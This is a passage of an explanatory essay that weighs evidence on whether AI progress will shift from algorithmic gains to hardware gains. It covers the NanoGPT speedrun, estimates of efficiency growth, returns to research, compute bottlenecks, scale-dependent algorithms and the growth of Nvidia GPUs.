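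The author admits uncertainty, and later added a note about Taalas, a company that seems to be building chips for one specific AI model. The chips look extremely fast but can hold only models of limited size. One reader complained that much of the essay amounts to saying that if something were possible, somebody would have done it by now. That criticism is fair, since people could have said the same before many inventions that worked. The essay's points about physical size are stronger. For instance, optical components must be about as large as the wavelength of the light they carry, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors.

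A levelling-off in 30 years would leave plenty of time for a shift to happen first. The slower chip progress that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected doesn't rule out a shift either. A hundredfold gain over 15 years is only about 36% a year, but chips improving at that rate would still overtake algorithms improving by 20% a year. To rule out a shift, pessimists about chips must also assume that algorithms will keep improving faster than chips. According to the essay on Splitting Infinity, as chip progress slows, innovation is likely to move to power supply, cooling, AI software and the links between chips.

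### What each view predicts

The four views differ most clearly on what would happen to algorithms if compute stopped growing. They overlap more on chips, since people who expect a shift and people who expect chips to level off can both point to chip design as the best source of near-term gains. No one has published predictions for all four measurements in the table, so several entries are inferred from the arguments above.

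| View | Efficiency gains when compute is held constant | Gains when compute growth slows | Split of chip gains between design and process | Time from laboratory material to factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The shift** | Shrink until they are smaller than the gains from chips | Overall progress slows almost as much as compute does, because algorithms add little | Design leads at first; manufacturing processes and materials matter more later | Long at first, then shorter as AI speeds up research and factory building |
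| **Software goes far on its own** | Stay large, and may accelerate once AI does the research | Algorithms keep improving quickly, with some delay from scarce experiments | Makes little difference during the decisive period | Too long to matter during the decisive period |
| **Algorithms and chips improve together** | Fall well below the historical rate, because old ideas stop paying off at new scales | Algorithmic gains slow as well | Hard to separate; the largest gains come from designing chips and algorithms together | Six to ten years before new materials matter, if factories can use them at scale |
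| **Chips level off too** | Uncertain, but any very large gain has to come mostly from here | Progress depends increasingly on algorithms | Mostly design, with smaller and smaller gains from process | About 20 years from the first demonstration |

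## How much algorithms can still gain on the same chips

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It is the nearest thing to an experiment in how far better algorithms alone would take an AI company, since no company has frozen its chip supply to find out.

Contestants have to reach a *loss* of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The chips, training data and target stay the same, but contestants can change the network's design, the low-level code, and the *optimizer*, which is the rule for adjusting the model's numbers during training. The model is tiny by current standards. It has about 124 million adjustable numbers, roughly as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

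### Two years of speedrun records

The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), 31 times faster than the first entry. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the developer Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. By that figure, the total gain is about 35-fold in a little over two years.

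Most of this speedup came from catching up with existing work. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas that contestants took straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented by a further factor of only 1.6. For example, one record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, which made training 30% faster. The most important invention was the Muon optimizer, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

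By January 2025, contestants had already used most of the ideas they could borrow. They cut the time by another 57% between then and April 2026, slightly less than a doubling of speed each year. This later rate is a better guide than the 35-fold total to what new research can do on fixed hardware.

The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, then fell by about a fifth in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes behind the fall. None saved more than about four seconds, and eleven saved less than two. The changes included varying how much text the model processes at once and fetching data while the chips are busy.

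### Whether the gains are shrinking

A contest can keep producing records even as each one takes more work than the last. METR (2026) estimated the labour behind each gain by interviewing two of the most prolific contributors and having an AI model guess the hours spent on every record. Up to January 2025, making training 1% faster cost about $200 in labour. Since then, it has cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

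The apparent twelvefold rise in difficulty is exaggerated, because the early figure leaves out all the work that went into the papers. Once contestants had to find their own ideas, the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also weak, because the AI model's guesses matched the contributors' own estimates poorly. The contributors said that fewer ideas remained, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it.

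METR estimates that the whole contest took only 1,650 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time researcher. The contributors didn't need many chips either. The two METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is only weak evidence that software can advance on fixed hardware, because a training run in this contest takes under two minutes, while checking an idea on a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

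AI agents have had a modest effect so far. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. Two found nothing that held up when METR repeated the runs. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, whereas $10,000 of human labour should buy a gain of about 4%. The agents might have achieved more for the money in a more efficient set-up, since most of the cost was chip time for experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents improving the record on a related track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut it by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

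METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for signs that AI has sped up seven kinds of software and algorithm research, including the speedrun, and finds no clear acceleration in any of them. METR adds that AI companies could be making faster progress without publishing it.

The older histories in that collection also help us judge whether algorithmic gains run out. On a fixed machine, the chess program Stockfish gained an average of about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became only about 1.4 times faster over four annual releases, although some algorithms of this type used to double in speed every year. Progress on the theory of matrix multiplication has almost stopped. The exponent that describes how the work grows with matrix size fell from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements since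 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024 in total.

Some algorithms, such as those for multiplying matrices, reach diminishing returns, while others, such as chess programs, keep improving for a long time. Training a language model is probably more like writing a chess program, because it has many separate parts that people can improve.

The speedrun is an imperfect guide to larger models. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale. On the other hand, the contest leaves out better training data and everything developers do after the main training run, both of which have contributed a lot to recent AI progress.

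### How much efficiency improves each year

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress made training to GPT-2's loss 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times faster each year. They offer this as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency, but it measures training time, and the compute required fell much less.

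According to METR, the figure of roughly 700 comes from an analysis by Parker Whitfill and includes ways of making the same chips calculate faster, such as using less precise numbers. The number of operations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or around 30-fold over the seven years. Faster calculation would then account for the remaining factor of about 20. Future gains from higher utilisation are limited, because if software already keeps a chip busy half the time, keeping it busy all the time would only double its output.

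In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach gets nearly the same figure for operations, 1.6 a year. But he attributes much less to faster calculation, about 2.25-fold from 2019 to 2024 and 1.1-fold during the contest. The 2.25-fold figure is very uncertain because it depends on rough guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

Training cost has fallen by a similar factor to training time, but for partly different reasons. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calculated in January that training a model to match GPT-2 costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019. Part of that 600-fold drop comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that a dollar bought about 11 times as much peak computing speed in 2024 as in 2019. Dividing 600 by 11 leaves a factor of about 55 for software, or 1.8-fold a year.

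Estimates that cover more of AI development are generally higher. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain each year. Their range of five to fourteen months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times.

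In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and different colleagues later placed many AI tests on a single scale of capability. They used it to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given overall score fell by a factor of about 6 each year. The range was from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. In December 2025 they estimated *catch-up* progress at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catch-up progress measures how much less training compute later models need to match the first model that reached a given capability.

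Cunningham and colleagues list two more estimates for all AI software, 3.5 a year from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and 10 a year from Ho (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training run only | 1.5× at small scale, 2.5× for leading models |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | GPT-2-sized models, 2019–2026 | 1.6×, or about 2.2× with better data |
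| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | About 3× (1.8–5.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All software | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | About 6× (1–50) |
| Ho (2026) | All software | 10× |
| MIRI's team | Catch-up progress | 16–60× |

These figures differ so much partly because they count different things. The speedrun covers one small model with fixed data. Including better data and better use of it raises Gundlach's figure from 1.6 to about 2.2. Estimates for all software also include gains that developers make after the main training run.

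The size of the gain also depends on how performance is measured. A developer can choose training data that resembles a particular test, which raises the score more than it improves the model in general. Gundlach suspects that this may explain some of the gains from the FineWeb-Edu dataset, because researchers measured them on one sentence-completion test.

A company that wants to match last year's best model can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. This makes AI cheaper for users, but it can't by itself produce a model better than any that already exists. The catch-up figures therefore overstate how much algorithms can advance AI on fixed hardware.

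Most of these estimates count any improvement that growth in compute can't explain as algorithmic progress, so errors in the compute figures distort them. If a researcher underestimates a model's training compute by a factor of three, its algorithms will seem three times more efficient than they are. AI companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so the estimates for recent models are the least reliable.

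The choice between these estimates matters for the forecast of a shift. If algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.6 a year, they are barely ahead of compute per dollar, at 1.5, and a small slowdown would cause a shift in its weakest sense. If they improve by a factor of 3 or 10, the slowdown would have to be drastic. The estimates for all software are more relevant here than the speedrun figure because they match the broad meaning that forecasters give to "algorithms", but they come from years when compute was growing rapidly.

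### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues' estimate that software could become a trillion times more efficient comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. A trillion is 12 factors of ten, and they get there in four steps:

1. A human brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP over a lifetime of learning.
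2. The model after next would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train, if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of that model's computations were as useful as one of a person's, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less compute. That gives 5 factors of ten.
4. The brain isn't the best possible learner either. Improving on it would add another 4 to 10 factors, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint is 12.

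The brain figure is a guess, as such estimates usually are. It works out to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second over about 30 years (a billion seconds), but nobody knows how to convert what neurons do into floating-point operations. If the brain does 1,000 times as much, three of the 12 factors of ten disappear. The figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's learning abilities over hundreds of millions of years. Arguably, evolution's results are part of the brain's algorithm and an AI developer only has to find a good algorithm once, but finding it might take an enormous amount of research compute.

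The second step is a projection from March 2025. A run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would take a hundred million H100s about two months. The argument depends on how much compute today's algorithms would need to produce a system as capable as a person, not on whether the projection comes true. If 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP were enough, the gap with the brain would be only a factor of 1,000.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on the assumption in the third step. If the model could do far more than any person can, some of its compute would have gone toward those extra abilities, and its training would be less wasteful than the comparison suggests. If it were less capable than a person, the gap would be larger. Forethought acknowledges that each computation might be more or less useful than the brain's.

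The last step is the most speculative and accounts for more than half of the total. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who made the estimate of 4 to 10, give sensible reasons for expecting some improvement. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Brains have to fit inside a skull and run on very little energy. Some people also learn much better than others, which suggests that the typical brain is far from the best possible. These reasons don't establish whether the improvement would be a factor of ten thousand or ten billion.

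The total could therefore easily be wrong by several factors of ten. But only a very large error would put a hard limit close to today's algorithms. If gains continued at a tripling a year, it would take about 19 years to use up nine factors of ten, and about 25 years to use up 12.

### Returns to research

Diminishing returns could slow algorithms down long before then. How soon depends on the returns to research, *r*, which must exceed 1 for software progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. A simple version of the standard economic model shows why:

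**growth rate of efficiency = R ÷ A<sup>β</sup>**

Here *R* is research effort, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *β* describes how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. In this version, *r* equals 1/*β*. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* grows in proportion to *A*.

If *β* is 0.5, *r* is 2. When efficiency quadruples, there are four times as many AI researchers but progress is only twice as hard, so efficiency grows twice as fast as before. If *β* is 2, *r* is 0.5. The same fourfold gain makes progress 16 times harder, so even with four times as many researchers, efficiency grows only a quarter as fast as before.

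Each 1% gain in the speedrun cost the same, which would imply that *β* is about zero and *r* is enormous. But METR observed this over a single doubling of speed, far too little to extrapolate from.

Researchers usually estimate *r* from longer histories. When progress is steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, both in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and that inputs, mostly staff and research compute, also triple. That gives *r* = 1, the dividing line. They have no data on how AI companies divide their research spending, and they note that inputs may now be growing much faster. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth hasn't sped up to match, *r* is below 1.

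Davidson and Houlden put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Both ranges include values that imply acceleration and values that imply a slowdown. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because this research relies heavily on the same few estimates of past efficiency gains.

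### What AI would have to add to research

The model so far assumes that AI has already taken over research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question: is AI helping human researchers enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration now? Acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

**returns to research × research gain per capability point × capability points from better algorithms**

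Capability here means a model's score on an index from Epoch AI. Historically, tripling a model's training compute has raised its score by about 7 points, and the calculation assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The formula uses 6.5, the points gained when compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. With returns of 1, the condition becomes 1 × research gain × 6.5 > 1, so each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

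Tripling efficiency makes AI about 7 points more capable. If each point adds a little over 15% to research productivity, 7 points roughly triple it, which is just enough to make up for how much harder the next tripling will be.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an observed gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point.

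The 9% is probably too high. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4% a point. Research also depends on experiments, which don't finish four times sooner when people work four times faster. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

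AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in training Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened the whole training process by only 1%. If AI keeps improving the parts it is good at, the remaining parts take up a growing share of the work, and progress can slow again after what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

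Tadepalli models a related problem. More efficient AI allows more automated researchers to run, but they can work only on tasks AI can do. As AI becomes more capable, it can do more tasks, but on fixed hardware the same number of researchers is spread across them. Many copies of a mediocre researcher can't replace an exceptional one, so self-sustaining acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly.

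Software progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The model leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments and training, so the true odds with fixed hardware may be lower.

The result depends heavily on how quickly algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. With Ho's more recent estimate of 10 times a year and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and even a gain of 9% per point would be enough. With Gundlach and colleagues' low figure of 1.5 times a year for small models, the threshold rises to about 42%. The speed of improvement also matters in Tadepalli's simulations, where progress becomes self-sustaining in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the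 slowest.

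## Whether algorithmic gains depend on growing compute

Past algorithmic gains came while compute was growing quickly, and future gains might be smaller on fixed hardware for three reasons. Some algorithms save more compute on larger training runs. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. And a new chip can make it worthwhile to use a method that was too slow on older chips.

### Algorithms that save more on larger runs

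Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. In a small transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, they replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

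No single change made much difference. A newer way of encoding the position of each word cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (a simple step inside each layer) cut it by a factor of 1.17. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors, including the one for replacing an older kind of network with a transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues found only a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the complete modern system with the complete old one. They liken measuring the factors separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

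For changes they couldn't test well at this size, the researchers used other researchers' estimates: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each piece of text), up to 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Combined with the changes they tested themselves, these account for a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

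They then tested whether some of the gains are scale-dependent. Forecasters often measure an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which compute would have to grow to get the same result without it. For a scale-dependent improvement, this factor changes with the size of the training run.

The most important example is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, a leading design for language models before 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

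**loss above the minimum = constant ÷ compute<sup>α</sup>**

The minimum is the loss that would remain however good the model was, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The transformer's advantage is how many times as much compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. With these exponents, it grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at one level of loss and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes larger runs to reach. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017, when the transformer came out, suggests the LSTM would need about 77 times as much.

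The other large gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases both by a factor of about 3.2. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules are about equally good for a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and the newer rule works better for larger runs.

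At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better rule 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, they give about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer and the better rule, the two changes that depend on scale, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

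A company with fixed hardware gets only a one-time gain from adopting a scale-dependent algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole period may have been as low as 20-fold. Chips that double in performance every two years improve 32-fold in a decade, so chips may already have contributed more than algorithms for developers working at that scale.

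Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, but only 155-fold for runs that stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so a developer who already had a transformer in 2017 would have gained very little at that scale.

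### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates from these experiments to training runs around 100,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated total gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the curves fixed to their measurements at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they didn't, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total.

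The LSTM may also be an unfairly weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and put far less effort into LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did between two optimizers. SGD long seemed much worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much of the past gain depended on growing compute. They treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies in which it grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at only 10<sup>20</sup>.

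Gundlach and colleagues didn't test training data, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public datasets from different years with different years' methods for building and training models. They kept compute constant within each comparison and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from 2019 to 2025 methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, newer data and methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.57 a year.

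This is real progress at constant compute, and most of it came from data rather than new network designs. It may not last, because most of the datasets are different selections from the same collection of web pages, which developers can't keep filtering forever. Patel and Han also think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a much wider range of text.

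It is hardest to tell whether the newest kinds of progress depend on growing compute. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, developers reward a model when it succeeds. The model must succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward, so the method may work poorly on small models. Forethought thinks this makes the method scale-dependent but finds no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI points out that AI capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

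Even if algorithmic gains depend on scale, future progress on fixed hardware could still be fast. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute lets researchers usefully test a new set of algorithms. If compute stopped growing at a very high level, many of these algorithms might still be undiscovered, and the past rate of progress at small scales would be a poor guide to future progress. This is only a possibility, but it means that when chips stop improving may matter as much as whether they do.

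### Testing ideas takes compute

The transformer showed only a modest gain in small training runs, so researchers needed large ones to discover its full advantage. Other ideas looked good on small models but disappointed on large ones, and Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many of these, according to Epoch AI. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers this dependence on scale a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion. If the important improvements only show up in large experiments, automated researchers on fixed hardware would spend much of their time waiting for results.

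Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of experiments, perhaps by choosing and designing them better. If σ is below 1, additional researchers help less and less, and progress eventually depends on getting more compute. The standard formula, with equal weight on research compute *K* and research labour *L*, is:

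**research effort = (½*K*<sup>s</sup> + ½*L*<sup>s</sup>)<sup>1/s</sup>, where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, and AI then provides 100 times as much research labour while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, s is ½, and effort becomes (½ + ½ × 10)<sup>2</sup>, or about 30. If σ is 0.5, s is −1, and effort becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2. It would still be about 2 with a million times the labour.

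*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the paper's model, if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company minimising its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

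Their first version counts all research compute and gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute. Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models. Those models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

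Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ, counting all research compute | σ, counting experiments at leading scale |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But in the last row, even the more optimistic version falls below 1, so the estimate of how easily labour can replace compute depends partly on how one calculates the price of a chip.

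The second version has a worse problem. AI companies rarely reveal how much compute they spend on research, so Whitfill and Wu took one report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under that assumption, every company has enough research compute for a third of a full-size experiment every year. Because that number never changes, the data can't show what companies would do if it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

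The second version still captures an important limit on experiments. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the leading models just as much, so the number of experiments a company can run at leading scale stays the same. In their model, using small experiments to predict the results of large ones doesn't help unless researchers get better at making such predictions, as AI researchers might.

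A value of σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large acceleration either. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then make software progress at most about 30 times faster. At that rate, algorithms would improve as much in 12 days as they now do in a year, at least until the remaining ideas became harder to find.

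If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the returns to research are lower when only labour grows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so only a third of the returns would remain. Their figures for OpenAI since late 2022 imply returns of just under 1 when both inputs grow, and therefore about 0.3 when compute is fixed. With returns that low, software progress would slow down even if AI did all the research.

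*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, and projects that halving compute growth would lead to about 45% slower growth in the length of tasks AI can do.

### Algorithms fitted to chips

An algorithm's speed depends on the chip as well as on the number of calculations. The transformer became practical partly because it suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. During training, it can process a whole passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish one piece of text before starting the next. Gundlach and colleagues count only the calculations, so their 77-fold advantage for the transformer leaves out this gain in speed.

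FlashAttention is a newer example. Transformers compare each piece of text with many others, which produces a large table of scores. Older software wrote the table to the memory beside the processor and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the processor's fast memory. Gundlach and colleagues note that techniques like this save time and energy without reducing the number of calculations. Patel and Han include it among the improvements that mattered mainly because they let developers use more compute.

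A new chip can therefore change which ideas are good. Suppose that a training job spends 4 hours calculating and 6 hours moving data, 10 hours in all. Someone invents a method that halves the calculating but doubles the data movement. The job would take 14 hours, so researchers reject it. The next chip calculates no faster but moves data four times as fast. The original job now takes 5.5 hours, and the rejected method takes 5. (Real chips do some of both at once, which complicates the sum but not the point.)

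Even after researchers had run out of ideas to try on the old chip, some of the ideas they had rejected would be worth retesting on the new one. Low-precision number formats are similar, because they save much more time on chips with circuits designed for them.

This is one way new chips could restart software progress, as Davidson and colleagues expect. Nobody seems to have measured separately how much it would add. In the example, the chip makes the job 1.8 times faster and the revived method adds only another 10%.

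### Efficient models from scarce chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that was short of chips but did not fall steadily behind, which suggests that algorithmic progress doesn't need a growing supply of them. American export controls limited its access to Nvidia's best chips, and it trained its V3 model on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, writing much of its software to work around the slower links. Its reasoning model came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release, apparently with less training compute.

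Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, particularly if DeepSeek also used *distillation*, training its model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capability with about 3% of the training compute. Any such savings depend partly on the chips that trained the stronger model.

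DeepSeek's success is good evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency and that a company can catch up without matching the leader's compute. It doesn't show whether the leaders could keep advancing if everyone's compute stopped growing. DeepSeek also had thousands of modern chips and could draw on ideas that better-equipped companies had already tested.

Epoch AI provides more direct evidence about fixed hardware by comparing two OpenAI models that took about the same amount of compute to train. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge. This implies that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, at a far larger scale than in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. But the comparison excludes any compute that went into larger models used to produce training data, and OpenAI's research compute grew enormously between the two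 releases.

### An experiment that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly giving researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves algorithms. Without random assignment, the effects of compute and talent would be hard to separate, since the best researchers often work where there are the most chips. They also want tests of whether algorithms developed on small runs still work on large ones, and experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

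A company could combine these ideas in one study. For a year, it would give some research teams a fixed number of chips and double other teams' chips every few months. It would then use each team's algorithms to train models with several amounts of compute, such as 10<sup>19</sup>, 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, with the same data and no help from larger models.

If the frozen teams improved efficiency nearly as much as the others, and their gains held up in the largest runs, research compute would not be much of a bottleneck. If the frozen teams fell far behind, σ is probably low. If the best algorithms helped far more at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP than at 10<sup>19</sup>, the experiment would have measured scale-dependence at realistic sizes instead of extrapolating it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* identifies this last comparison as the direct evidence that estimates of algorithmic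 progress need, but leaves it to future work.

A single run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would take a thousand H100s about four days. A leading AI company could easily do this, but most universities couldn't. Tests at the size of the newest models would cost far more, and Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question completely. To learn how much algorithmic gains depend on fitting algorithms to chips, the company would also have to give some teams a new generation of chips and other teams enough old chips to match the new ones' total speed, then see whether the teams chose different methods.

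## Where past gains in AI chips came from

Most of the recent gains in AI chips came from changing what the transistors do. Better transistors, which depend on new materials and manufacturing processes, contributed much less. This matters because people who expect AI progress to shift from algorithms to hardware assume that chips will keep improving quickly, as they have for decades.

### How fast Nvidia's chips have improved

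*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted growth rates to the specifications of 102 graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Nvidia first designed GPUs to draw images, and they do many simple calculations at once. The paper's main measure is peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which are each stored as 16 binary digits.

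| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit speed, skipping zeros where possible | 73% | 1.27 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
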